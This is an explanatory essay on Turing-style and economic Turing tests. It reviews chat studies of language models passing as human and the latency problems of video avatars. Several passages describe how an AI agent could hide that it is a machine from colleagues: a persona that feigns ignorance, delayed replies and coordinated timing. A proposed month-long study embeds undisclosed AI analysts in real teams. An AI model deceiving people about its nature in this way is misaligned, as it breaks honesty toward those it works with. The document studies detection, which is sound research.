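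Ng also wanted his test to reduce the hype about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. He complained that companies used the term for much less. He had met school students who avoided certain subjects because they thought AGI would soon make them pointless, and chief executives who planned projects around abilities that AI was unlikely to have within a year or two. He would therefore count it as a good outcome if every system failed his test.

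The proposal leaves a lot to the judge. A week in a call centre tests only call-centre work, and Ng doesn't say how many different jobs a candidate must do to count as general. He also doesn't say who grades the work or whether the graders know which candidate is the machine. They shouldn't know, because a clumsy phone call may sound worse to someone who knows a machine made it. Newman sensibly suggested comparing the machine with people who normally do the job. They will usually be better at it than the average person, but they are the people an employer would otherwise hire.

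### Mann's employer who decides whether to hire

In a July 2025 podcast interview, Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described an "economic Turing test" that he liked but had not invented (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025). In this test, an employer contracts an agent for one month or three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role.

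A pass covers one role, so Mann proposed testing a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. If AI could pass for about 50% of jobs, weighted by money, he would call it transformative. He said the exact threshold didn't matter much. He prefers the term "transformative AI" to "AGI" because he cares more about whether AI is changing the economy and society than whether it can do everything. The episode page on Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, nevertheless presents his idea as a test for AGI.

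Weighting jobs by wages can change the result considerably. In an economy with 60 cashiers earning $30,000 each and 40 analysts earning $90,000 each, the analysts would hold 40% of the jobs but earn two-thirds of the wages. An AI that passed only as an analyst would cross Mann's threshold, but one that passed only as a cashier would not, even though it could do 60% of the jobs.

A month's contract is much better evidence than an interview. Newman quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who pointed out that people are used to watching someone do one task well and guessing what else that person can do. These guesses are fairly reliable for humans, but an AI can be excellent at one task and hopeless at another that seems closely related. A human candidate who explains discounted cash flow perfectly in an interview can probably also find last month's spreadsheet, but an employer would have to check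 whether an AI could.

Mann's version has no human control group, however, and employers turn down people too. If a company keeps only 60% of its human contractors, an AI that it keeps 60% of the time has done as well as they have. Whether a company keeps a contractor also depends on price and on who else is available. A company short of analysts in January may keep one that it would have let go in June.

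### Hiring value and disguise

Whether a candidate seems human doesn't affect its result on Ng's test, except perhaps with customers who hang up on machines. A candidate that everyone takes for a likable human colleague still fails if it can't learn to process a refund.

Mann still conceals what the agent is until the employer has decided, which mainly keeps prejudice for or against machines from affecting the decision. Nobody has asked the employer to look for a machine, so oddities count against the agent only if they make it a worse worker. An employer might well keep an analyst who never talks about weekends and answers every message in four tidy paragraphs if the forecasts are good.

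The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, drops the requirement that an AI pass as human. He observes that a vast range of business tasks need only a computer, and imagines an AI that knows a company's history and can sell, hire and plan for it while a small team of human managers checks its work. Earnings are easier to measure than how human an AI seems, but they are an imperfect measure of ability, since a lucky bet or a spam campaign could also bring in a million dollars.

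Barnett's test and the two-hour Metaculus test involve no work, so an employer can't use them to judge whether the machine is worth hiring. The table lists the differences.

| Test | Duration | Channel | Judge | Work product | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test | At least two consecutive hours | Any, if it allows natural language | AI experts trying to expose the machine | None | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the human players |
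| Metaculus two-hour test | Two hours | Text, images and audio files | People with instructions to ask hard questions and unmask the machine | None from the conversation | No set percentage; one well-designed demonstration is enough |
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Several days | A computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom, but no webcam | The person who designs the work | Tasks from a real job, such as customer calls | The AI works as well as a skilled human |
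| Mann's economic Turing test | One month or three months | Whatever the job uses | An employer | The paid work of the contract | The employer decides to hire the agent, which turns out to be a machine |

None of these tests measures both whether colleagues notice the machine and whether it does the job as well as a human control.

### A month as a financial analyst

Newman wanted to evaluate AI with trial projects, but he couldn't see how to design a self-contained project for a job that involves a lot of contact with colleagues. An alternative is to run the test inside real teams. The following sketch describes such a test for a remote financial analyst.

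Several companies together recruit 80 analysts for a month, one for each of 80 teams. Forty are AI agents and 40 are human contractors with the experience the job normally requires. A lottery decides which teams get an AI agent and which get a human. Both groups use the same chat, shared folders and weekly video call, with cameras on, and neither may meet colleagues in person. The human analysts may use any AI tools that the company's own staff use, because it is now unusual for an analyst never to use a chatbot.

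The managers don't know which kind of analyst they have. A small study group handles identity checks, accounts and pay, and stays out of the teams' work. It also gives the agents copies of the company's files and no power to make payments, so that a bad mistake can be corrected without affecting a payment to a supplier.

Consent is harder to arrange, because people who know that a new colleague may be an AI will watch for one. The companies could ask staff months ahead whether they would join a study in which some new colleagues over the coming year might be machines. Staff could refuse or withdraw without giving a reason, and everyone who took part would learn the truth at the end. The human analysts would also have to agree to the risk that colleagues might accuse them of being machines. The analysts would deal only with staff, because clients have not consented. The teams would still be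 more suspicious than ordinary colleagues, which would make the test somewhat harder than real life.

The work should build on itself, and every analyst should get equivalent tasks:

- In the first week the analyst takes over a forecast from the person who used to maintain it, and learns how the company classifies its costs.
- In the second, the analyst writes the monthly report on why spending differed from the budget. The study group has planted one error in the source data, such as a column in the wrong currency.
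- In the third, the manager changes an assumption halfway through a task, and a colleague asks about something the analyst said in the first week.
- In the last week the analyst presents the next quarter's forecast on a video call and answers questions about it.

At the end of the month, each manager decides whether to renew the contract at the normal salary. The study group waits until after this decision to ask the team for a single verdict, human or machine, so that the question doesn't influence the renewal. A joint verdict lets colleagues combine what they noticed.

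The organisers publish the pass rule before anyone starts. The AI passes if two statements hold, each with a 95% confidence interval lying wholly on the right side of the limit:

- Teams call the AI analysts machines at a rate less than 20 percentage points above the rate at which they call the human analysts machines.
- Managers renew the AI analysts' contracts at a rate less than 20 points below the rate for the human analysts.

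The margin of error for a difference between two groups of size n is 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two observed shares. Suppose teams mistake 8 of the 40 human analysts for machines. If they also call 8 of the AI analysts machines, the difference is zero and the margin is about 17.5 points, so the AI passes this half of the rule. If they call 9 of the AI analysts machines, the interval reaches just over 20 points and the AI fails.

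With groups of this size, even a perfect imitation would fail by chance about four times in ten on the verdicts alone. Cutting that to one in five would take about 63 analysts in each group. The twenty-point margin is also much wider than the five points suggested earlier for short chats, but narrowing it to five would take hundreds of analysts in each group. A company that hires one AI and one human for a month will learn something about both, but it can't show that they are indistinguishable.

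A protocol in *Does the Adversarial Turing Test Exist?* compares how often judges identify the AI with how often they mistake a human for an AI, and calls the result a strong pass if the AI's rate is lower. It requires fresh judges each time, publication of the anonymised data, and a standard AI with no special training for the test. It checks whether judges identify the AI more often when they rank its answers best. The analyst study should make the same check on its reports, since the agents that get the most praise may also attract the most suspicion.

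Even an agent that passed would have gone undetected for only one month. An agent with the 1% daily risk of a revealing slip assumed earlier would have about an 80% chance of getting through 22 working days undetected, but a much lower chance of lasting a year.

### When a useful machine fails

An AI could do the work of half the financial analysts in a country and still fail Barnett's test within a minute if it always refused to write an obscene limerick, because informed judges would soon learn to ask for one. Its employers would not care about the refusal, and some might see it as an advantage. Critics of using adversarial tests as a target for forecasts have made the general point that people may still be able to identify machines by some trick question long after machines have transformed the economy.

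Some philosophers would expect such tricks to exist forever. Philosophy Now's *Detecting Androids* assumes that engineers could give an android working limbs and senses, but concludes that people would always be able to detect one that humans had designed and built. Even if this is true, it may not help a judge much, because a difference that takes a year to discover will not decide a two-hour test. Developers can also train a model to avoid a trick once it becomes widely known.

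One objection to hard tests is that a useful machine might fail them. The usual reply is that a machine that passes has clearly reached human-level ability. If experts spend two hours trying to expose a machine and can't, it is difficult to argue that the machine falls short of people in conversation.

That defence works for conversation but not for employment. A machine might pass a two-hour test and still lose track of a forecast over a quarter, cost more to run than an analyst's salary, or be barred from the job by regulation. It could therefore become economically important after passing as easily as before. Anyone who treats the date of a pass as the latest date for economic change assumes that a machine that can talk like an expert for two hours can also do the expert's job.

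A month-long test makes a better upper mark, because a machine can't pass it without doing work that managers would pay for. It also deals with the limerick problem, if the organisers publish the renewals and the verdicts separately. Suppose managers renew the contracts of 36 of the 40 AI analysts, but their teams correctly identify 35 of the 40 as machines. The AI would fail the test, but finance directors would probably care more about the renewals.

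## Language models in text conversation, 2023 to 2026

Most tests of language models are much shorter than a month-long contract, with a judge typing to strangers for about five minutes. They are still the best evidence on whether people can recognise a model from its writing. In 2023, people correctly identified the machine somewhat more often than not. In 2025, judges chose one model as the human over a real person in nearly three out of four tests.

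### Early tests with one hidden party

The online game Human or Not?, in which players chatted for two minutes, produced the first large set of results in 2023. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that 60% of players recognised the models, while *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* reports 62%.

The game's bots had ready-made personalities and backstories, used slang and replied after deliberate delays. The Ariel University researchers object that these features make the game a test of how well the developers disguised the model rather than how well it can think. That objection is fair for a test of intelligence, but anyone who secretly put an AI agent in an office job would disguise it too, so a test of whether AI can pass as a colleague needs to include the disguise.

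In 2024 Jones and Bergen ran a smaller and more careful experiment. They recruited 500 people through Prolific and let each of them play only once, so nobody could learn from an earlier round. About 100 acted as the human players. The rest each questioned a person, GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 or ELIZA for up to five minutes. As mentioned earlier, GPT-4 had a pass rate of 54% and real people 67%. GPT-3.5 scored 50% and ELIZA 22%. The researchers had expected GPT-4 to do better than GPT-3.5, but the difference was not significant.

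The title of the 2024 study claims more than these figures support, since the gap between real people and GPT-4 was statistically significant. If half the hidden parties had been people and half GPT-4, the judges would have been right 56.5% of the time (the average of 67% and 46%), which is poor but better than guessing.

Jones and Bergen report that a later version of the experiment added OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judges took for a human 77% of the time. Lenient judging could explain a pass rate that high, but it could not explain a high win rate in a three-party test.

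### The three-party games

Jones and Bergen reported their three-party games in a March 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in May 2026, with an additional, longer experiment.

The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, in a repeat of the experiment, 158 people from Prolific. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human being questioned. The judge saw two chats side by side, sent the first message in each, and could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which chat partner was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

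In their four rounds as judge, players met GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt, one of those two models with only minimal instructions, and a control, which was either ELIZA or GPT-4o with minimal instructions. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona and the two main models as the strongest candidates from an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

The analysis covered 1,023 games. The median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, so a typical judge sent each party about four messages before deciding. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human, and it includes the later fifteen-minute games.

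| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
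| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With both groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% and 38%. With only the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA, although both are far more capable than a set of rules from the 1960s. The judges in those games must have been detecting mostly the models' default manner, which the persona replaced.

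Every machine did worse against the undergraduates, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Students at one university can test each other on local knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ELIZA also did worse and judges don't need local knowledge to identify it. The students may have been better judges.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment to address the objection that four messages are too few. In it, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games. Nobody could stop early, so every game lasted the full 15 minutes, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then.

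GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, or 59.3%. This was only just significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests. LLaMa-3.1 won 55.6%, which was not significantly different from chance, and ELIZA won 16.8%.

Both language models passed, but the extra time may still have helped the judges a little. LLaMa-3.1 is the fairest comparison because it played Prolific judges with a persona prompt at both game lengths. Its win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither fall is statistically significant on its own, but both are what one would expect if extra time helps judges. Within the five-minute games, judges also did better against LLaMa-3.1 when the game went on longer.

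GPT-5's 59% is also well below GPT-4.5's 76% with Prolific judges. That difference could be due to the time or the model, and the experiment can't separate them.

### Whether the judges tried hard enough

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticizes the five-minute games. The players earned no bonus for a correct answer and took no quiz on the instructions. They also switched between judging and being judged, which might confuse them. A judge who had caught one machine might look for the same quirks in the next game and be misled by a different model. In the Ariel team's own dual-chat test, which did pay a bonus, conversations averaged 14 messages, compared with about eight in the five-minute games.

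The models still passed in the fifteen-minute games, where conversations were longer than the Ariel ones, which addresses the complaint about message counts. The games don't address the complaint about incentives, and the Ariel results can't settle it because the team's two tests differed in several ways besides pay.

Judges in two other three-party experiments usually identified the AI, which seems to support the critics. In the untimed game described earlier, 36 of 37 judges identified GPT-4-Turbo. The Ariel researchers also cite ten games of about seven minutes each that Restrepo Echavarría ran over WhatsApp, in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 nine times. Neither experiment paid a bonus, though, so incentives can't explain these results. The choice of model and prompt is a more likely explanation. Jones and Bergen's judges, who received no bonus, identified GPT-4o 79% of the time when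 it had only the minimal prompt.

A cleaner test would use GPT-5 with the persona prompt and vary only the judges' pay. If a large bonus lowered GPT-5's win rate to 30%, the published passes would mostly reflect the judges' lack of effort. The ELIZA control can't rule this out, because judges can spot ELIZA with little effort.

### What the persona prompt says

The 2024 experiment used a persona similar to the introverted, slang-using young person of the 2025 games, and Jones and Bergen published the 2024 prompt in full. In it, the model plays a Prolific worker who expects the game to be fun and doesn't intend to try very hard to convince anybody. The character is blunt, a bit sassy and bad at spelling. It types mostly in lowercase, leaves out apostrophes, swears occasionally and never writes a full sentence where a word or two will do. It may use a little current slang but no dated slang.

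The prompt also warns the model not to overdo any of this, especially at the start, because people take a while to relax with a stranger. The warning was sensible, because when judges in 2024 called a person or a GPT model an AI, their most common reasons included that the other party seemed to be forcing a persona or was too informal.

The rest of the prompt supplied a cover story. The software gave the model a common American first name and a home city, favouring cities where people were likely to be free to play at that hour. It added the languages spoken there, the local time and how much of the game was left. It also listed recent news and chart-topping songs, because the model's training data ended before the experiment. If the judge asked about the weather, the model had instructions to make an educated guess.

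Without a persona, GPT-4.5 was still told that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, but it apparently didn't work out how. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen took this to suggest that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that requires. Newer models may have improved at this, but the fifteen-minute experiment didn't test it, because GPT-5 played only with the persona.

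The human players had no persona to follow. Jones and Bergen suggest that the players might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This is plausible, and it would mean that part of the model's lead came from the persona it was given.

### How the replies are timed

In the 2024 experiment, the software calculated the delay before each of the machine's messages from this formula:

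delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the previous message) + thinking time

The first multiplier imitates typing at about 40 words a minute, and the second imitates reading. Both vary slightly at random from message to message. The thinking time is also random and, as with people, occasionally long.

With the delay added to hide the model's speed, a 30-character reply to a 60-character question takes about 12 seconds plus thinking time. A reply at the 300-character limit takes more than a minute and a half, a third of the game. The prompt therefore told the model to keep most messages under 30 characters. Short replies also helped hide the model's prose by giving judges less to examine.

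The researchers removed other clues from the interface. An animation showing that the other party was typing started two to five seconds after each message, whether or not anybody was typing. Judges waited about as long to be matched with a machine as with a person. Nobody could paste text into the chat. In a real office, colleagues' chat software would show when an agent was online and typing, so the agent would have to produce convincing signals itself.

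### Why it helps to know less

The 2024 persona is bad at maths, doesn't know much and isn't embarrassed to admit it. If a judge writes in a language the persona doesn't speak, the model has to say it doesn't understand. These instructions hide the fact that the model knows far more than any one person, which is the easiest way to recognise a language model.

Suppose a judge asks both parties a question that only one person in ten could answer. If only one party doesn't know the answer, the judge picks that party as the human, and otherwise guesses. A model that always answers correctly will be identified 95% of the time, because the human doesn't know the answer in nine games out of ten and the judge guesses in the tenth. If the model answers only as often as people do, the judge will be right half the time.

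A model that never answers does even better. In one game out of ten, the human knows the answer, so the judge takes the human for the machine. In the other nine, the judge guesses, so the model wins 55% of the time overall (10% plus half of 90%). These figures are invented, but they show how a machine could score above 50% by seeming more ignorant than the people it competes with.

Real judges used this clue with some success. One of them picked a party as the human because it had made an error. Bergen thought the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, rather than by showing how much they knew.

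The strategy works because strangers on Prolific have no reason to expect each other to know anything in particular. An analyst's colleagues would expect the analyst to know how depreciation works, and would be surprised by fluent Estonian. The agent would need believable limits to its knowledge and would have to keep them consistent from day to day, so that it didn't recite a tax rule from memory on Tuesday after failing to explain it on Monday.

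### Questions that expose the machine

Most judges made small talk. In the 2025 games, 61% of conversations included questions about the other party's day, job or other personal details, and 50% included questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% of games, judges asked directly whether the other party was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had expected.

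Small talk about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective ways for judges to tell a model from a person. Jones and Bergen attribute this to the training data, since people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces that a model has plenty to imitate. Saying something nonsensical or trying to override the model's instructions worked best, but few judges tried either.

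In the 2024 results, by contrast, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths were right 78% of the time, compared with about 60% for all judges. Judges who accused the other party of being an AI were right 80% of the time, though many had probably decided before making the accusation.

The 2024 and 2025 percentages don't measure the same thing. A quarter of the judges in 2024 were talking to ELIZA, which would fail questions about first love and algebra alike, and the 2025 games always included a real person for comparison. Newer models may have learned to talk about experience, but we can't conclude that from comparing these percentages.

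These figures don't show that asking a particular question makes verdicts more accurate, because good judges may choose different questions from poor ones. The undergraduates asked more about maths and logic, while the Prolific judges more often asked about emotions or tried to get the other party to say something taboo. But the undergraduates were more accurate with almost every type of question, including the ones the Prolific judges preferred, so other people wouldn't necessarily become as accurate by asking the same questions.

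Judges were relatively accurate when they cited a party's evasiveness, such as always answering a question with another question. They more often relied on writing style (27% of the reasons they gave in 2025) or on how smoothly the conversation went, and many said they could just tell.

### Reading a conversation without taking part

People on a team read many messages that a colleague wrote to somebody else. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how well people recognise a machine when they read a conversation without taking part in it. They took 500 transcripts from the first Jones and Bergen experiment, half with human players and half with machines, and gave 109 undergraduates 50 transcripts each.

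The original judges had been right about these conversations 64.8% of the time, but the readers were right only 48.6% of the time. The readers judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time, and real people only 58% of the time. However, they recognised ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random.

The readers couldn't ask their own questions or see how long each reply took. They also came from a different population, since the original judges had found the experiment through social media, and that difference may explain some of the gap. The readers did worse on longer transcripts. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the original judges ended a chat early when something gave the other party away, which would leave the clearest evidence in the shortest transcripts.

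Language models were even worse judges. GPT-4 was right 36.4% of the time and GPT-3.5 31.4%, so reversing their verdicts would have been more accurate. GPT-4 judged real people to be human in only 35% of cases, but judged the best GPT-4 player to be human in 71%. Its accuracy rose to 58% when the researchers showed it a series of 50 transcripts and let it see its earlier verdicts, without telling it which were right.

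### Experts and software as judges

The largest collection of such judgments is in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, revised in September 2025. They gathered 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The three language tasks were captioning an image, associating one word with another, and conversation. Two of the three visual tasks were naming an image's main colour and listing three things seen in it. In the third, a device tracked people's eyes as they looked around an image, and the models predicted where a person would look.

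The score for how easily judges recognised the machines is the average of two shares: how often judges called human answers human, and how often they called machine answers machine. A score of 0.5 means the judges did no better than chance, and 1.0 means they were always right. In the conversation task the shares were 66% and 47%, for a score of 0.57. The score was also 0.57 for captions, 0.53 for word associations, and about 0.57 or 0.58 for the visual tasks.

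These scores are less impressive than they look. In the conversation task, the judges read chats on set topics such as films or sport, and the parties weren't trying to expose each other. The judges of eye movements did no better than chance even when the researchers laid the movements over the wrong picture, which suggests that people are bad at reading eye movements, whether a human or a machine produced them.

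Zhang and colleagues had judges question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and the judges told them apart every time. Some of the model's replies were refusals that identified it as an artificial intelligence program. It also answered technical chemistry questions too easily and personal questions badly, and its reply times differed from a person's despite added delays. The judges were still right every time when the human players tried to imitate a machine.

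GPT-3.5 had passed as human half the time in the 2024 Jones and Bergen experiment. That was a two-party test, which is easier to pass, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the prompt also matters a lot. When Zhang and colleagues switched to LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, 28 judges no longer had a perfect record over 188 trials. The judges did better in conversations with more exchanges.

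Thirty-three AI experts also took the study's language tests, and they recognised machine answers more often than other people did. They were no better at recognising human answers, but they weren't significantly worse, so their advantage probably wasn't just a tendency to label answers as machine-written. In the Jones and Bergen experiments, people who said they knew more about language models had no such advantage. However, self-reported knowledge is a weak measure of expertise, and the 33 experts judged finished answers and couldn't choose the questions.

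Practice helped less. The researchers gave some judges a training round and told them after each answer whether they were right. These judges improved slightly in the next round, but not significantly.

A simple statistical classifier was better than people at recognising machine text. It labelled one sentence at a time as human or machine, using numbers that represented the sentence's meaning. It recognised 65% of human sentences and 67% of machine sentences, while people who read whole conversations recognised 66% and 47%. Blenderbot, the chatbot that people found hardest to detect, was the easiest for the classifier, so the classifier and people must rely on different cues.

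The classifier had trained on sentences from the same models it was tested on, though. On models outside its training data, it did slightly worse than people. A company scanning its staff's messages would have this problem, because it wouldn't know which model or persona to train on.

### From strangers to colleagues

Jones and Bergen conclude that current systems could replace people, without anyone noticing, in parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. Their results support this conclusion for someone who answers a customer's question about a late parcel, but they are much weaker evidence for the financial analyst. If the analyst and colleagues exchanged 20 messages a day, by the second day the colleagues would have more messages to judge from than the judges had in the fifteen-minute tests.

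Jones and Bergen argued in 2024 that their experiment probably understates how often people would be fooled in ordinary life, since most people aren't looking for a machine. This is likely true of a first contact, such as when a new analyst introduces herself in the team chat and asks where the budget files are.

The advantage shrinks as the team gets to know her and builds up the shared knowledge described earlier. Nobody in these games had months of this common ground. The undergraduates had a little, since they shared a campus, but they still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over their fellow students 69% of the time, so a little common ground is not enough to expose a good model.

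The format also made the models harder to detect. No message could exceed 300 characters, and a model could safely answer a hard question with "no idea". At work, people ask questions because they need the answers. If an analyst says she has no idea why travel costs doubled, her manager will ask her to find out and will then read a page of explanation. The persona that won the games would be a handicap at work. A finance team might tolerate an analyst who swears and types in lowercase, but it would wonder why her reports read as if someone else had written them.

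Timing is easier to disguise in most office chat than in these games. Nobody is surprised if a colleague takes 20 minutes to reply, because she may be in a meeting. The agent could finish its answer in seconds and send it after a believable delay. It would have to coordinate its timing across conversations, since a person writing a long explanation to one colleague can't also be answering three others.

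The experiments are also much less demanding than the long, informed, adversarial test described earlier, and fifteen minutes is only an eighth of its two hours. Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, and payment for correct answers to future work. Zhang and colleagues partly address the need for expert judges, but their experts never spoke to the machines they were judging.

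None of the judges in these experiments worked with the machine, so the experiments can't show which mistakes would give it away on the job. Showing too much knowledge is probably one of them. For example, a colleague might forward a long thread containing a supplier's complaint in Polish to an agent posing as an analyst. A helpful agent would deal with the complaint, and someone would then ask how the analyst knew Polish.

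## Speech and live video, 2023 to 2026

An agent posing as an analyst can take 20 minutes to answer a chat message. On the weekly video call, people notice a silence of a second or two, and they can watch the analyst's face while someone else talks. The agent therefore needs a real-time avatar, a synthetic face and voice generated fast enough for a live call.

### What a live call adds to text

People take turns in conversation very quickly. Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in video recordings in ten languages for *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009). The average gap was about 0.2 seconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish.

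People can start answering within 0.2 seconds of the end of a question, which is too little time to work out a reply. They do it by predicting how the sentence will end and preparing their answer while the other person is still talking. A program that starts work only when the question is over will reply late, even if it runs fast.

While listening, people also nod, smile or murmur "mm-hm" to show that they are following, without trying to take over the conversation. Linguists call these signals backchannels. *VideoFDB* (Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia and David AI, lists 11 such behaviours from real two-person video calls, including laughing, interrupting with a gesture, matching the other person's mood, and looking away during a pause.

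In one of their examples, a caller says "What do you think", pauses for a second and a half, and then goes on to ask what she should buy. A system that only has the sound may treat the pause as the end of her turn and start to answer. On video, she has looked away and raised her head, so a person would see that she was still thinking and wait.

A caller might also hold a receipt up to the camera or point at a bar in a chart, and she will expect the analyst to react without her describing it.

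### Where the delay builds up

Until recently most avatars ran on a chain of separate programs. Tavus, the start-up whose video trial came up earlier, sells several of the links under their own names:

- Perception: Raven-1 follows the caller's tone, expression and surroundings, and updates its reading within 300 milliseconds.
- Turn-taking: Sparrow-2 decides when to listen, wait or speak.
- Language model: this writes the reply.
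- Speech: a synthesiser turns the reply into sound.
- Face: Phoenix-4.5 generates a moving face and upper body to match the sound, which Tavus says takes 134 milliseconds.

The table gives a rough latency budget for one reply. Only the figure for the face was reported, and the others are plausible assumptions.

| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Caller's sound and picture reach the server | 50 ms |
| System waits for enough silence to decide that the caller has finished | 500 ms |
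| Speech recognition completes the transcript | 100 ms |
| Language model writes the first few words | 400 ms |
| Synthesiser produces the first sound | 150 ms |
| Renderer produces the matching face | 134 ms |
| Sound and picture reach the caller | 50 ms |
| Total | 1,384 ms |

The total is almost seven times the average human gap, even though each stage is quick and starts passing on its output before it finishes. If the language model must look up a figure in a budget file, the reply could easily take several seconds longer.

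The wait for silence adds the most delay, and a simple timer handles it poorly. A half-second timer would make the avatar talk over the caller who paused for a second and a half. A two-second timer would let her finish but would make every answer at least two seconds late. Turn-taking models instead predict whether the speaker has finished. Tavus says that an earlier version, Sparrow-1, based this prediction on hesitations, trailing sounds and the rhythm of the voice. If such a model cut the wait to 100 milliseconds, the total delay would still be nearly a second.

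Real chains can be slower than this budget. Mazumdar and colleagues used speech from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to drive two kinds of avatar, which responded 2.8 to 3.5 seconds later than people did. Coworkers might blame the delay on a bad connection, but they would find it odd if the picture never froze.

Connection time is a separate measure and matters much less here, because a colleague who appeared five seconds after joining a meeting would not seem unusual. *Avatar latency* (2026), from Anam, a competitor of Tavus, reports how long five avatar services took to show a face after the user pressed Start. The medians ranged from 2.8 seconds for Anam's own avatar to 5.4 seconds for LemonSlice's, with Tavus's Phoenix-4.5 at 5.0.

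The chain also loses information at each handoff between programs, as Tavus complains in *Griffin*, its October 2026 announcement of a new model. If a manager says "great work" sarcastically, the transcript contains only the two words, so the language model may thank her.

Avatars also have trouble appearing to listen. In the chains that Mazumdar and colleagues tested, the avatar's own speech controlled its face, so it could not nod while the caller spoke. A language model scored how appropriate the nonverbal signals were from 0 to 5, giving the avatars between 1.13 and 1.71 and real people 3.18. Newer chains can do better, and Tavus says its Phoenix-4 renderer, released in February 2026, generates active listening behaviour. But when Tavus tested its chain with the later Phoenix-4.5, only one person in 41 took the avatar for human.

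### Models that listen and speak at once

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, as people do. *DIVE* (2026), a benchmark paper that also surveys the field, lists the 2024 speech model Moshi as full-duplex. Some newer full-duplex models also take in video.

Such a model usually cuts time into short slices. The one in *DuplexOmni* (2026) uses slices of 480 milliseconds. In each slice it takes in the sound and one video frame from the previous slice, along with the conversation history, and produces its next piece of speech. If the caller interrupts, the model gets that sound in the following slice and can stop talking. An interruption that begins at a random moment waits an average of 240 milliseconds for the slice to end, and computing time adds to the delay.

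Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, uses 200-millisecond slices, which cuts the average wait to 100 milliseconds. According to *Native Interaction Models* (2026), the company's model reads one long sequence of alternating input and output slices. Silence is also an input, so the model doesn't need a separate timer to detect when a turn has ended. In each slice, it can speak, murmur or keep waiting.

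A model that has to act five times a second has little time to work through a hard question, so both systems pair the fast model with a slower one that runs in the background. If somebody asks the analyst for last quarter's margin, the fast model could say "let me pull that up" and keep listening while the slow one finds the number. People do much the same on calls, so the delay would not look strange.

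*Built in conversational interactivity*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists several real-time models released in 2026: MiniCPM-o 4.5 from OpenBMB in February, models from Google and Alibaba in March, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 in May. All of them take speech and pictures or video as input, reply in speech, and handle interruptions well.

They are worse at choosing when to speak. Mazumdar and colleagues played recordings of callers to seven models and measured how often each one spoke, or stayed quiet, when the situation called for it. The table gives results for five of the models with video input on.

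| Speaker | Right choice of when to speak | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 90% | 1.40 s |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 73% | 0.72 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 3.16 s |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime | 72% | 5.40 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 66% | 1.72 s |
| VITA-1.5 | 58% | 0.40 s |

The human delay of 1.4 seconds is seven times as long as Stivers and colleagues found. This is probably because these clips centre on moments when it is polite to wait, such as a thinking pause, while Stivers and colleagues timed answers to direct questions. VITA-1.5 was much faster than people and got the moment wrong in 42% of cases, so colleagues would think an analyst who answered that fast was rude before they suspected she was an AI.

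Most of these models also used video poorly. They typically sampled one frame per second, so a quick nod could fall between two frames. MiniCPM-o 4.5 allowed a higher rate, but above two frames per second its conversation got worse, and its fluency score fell from 3.55 to 2.33. Six of the seven models scored lower overall with video on than off, and the seventh scored the same.

In 87% of the clips, the model Mini-Omni2 told the caller what it could see of her, with openings such as "I can see you're". A human colleague would not begin most answers this way, so the habit would reveal in a meeting that the speaker is an AI.

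### Whether listeners recognise a cloned voice

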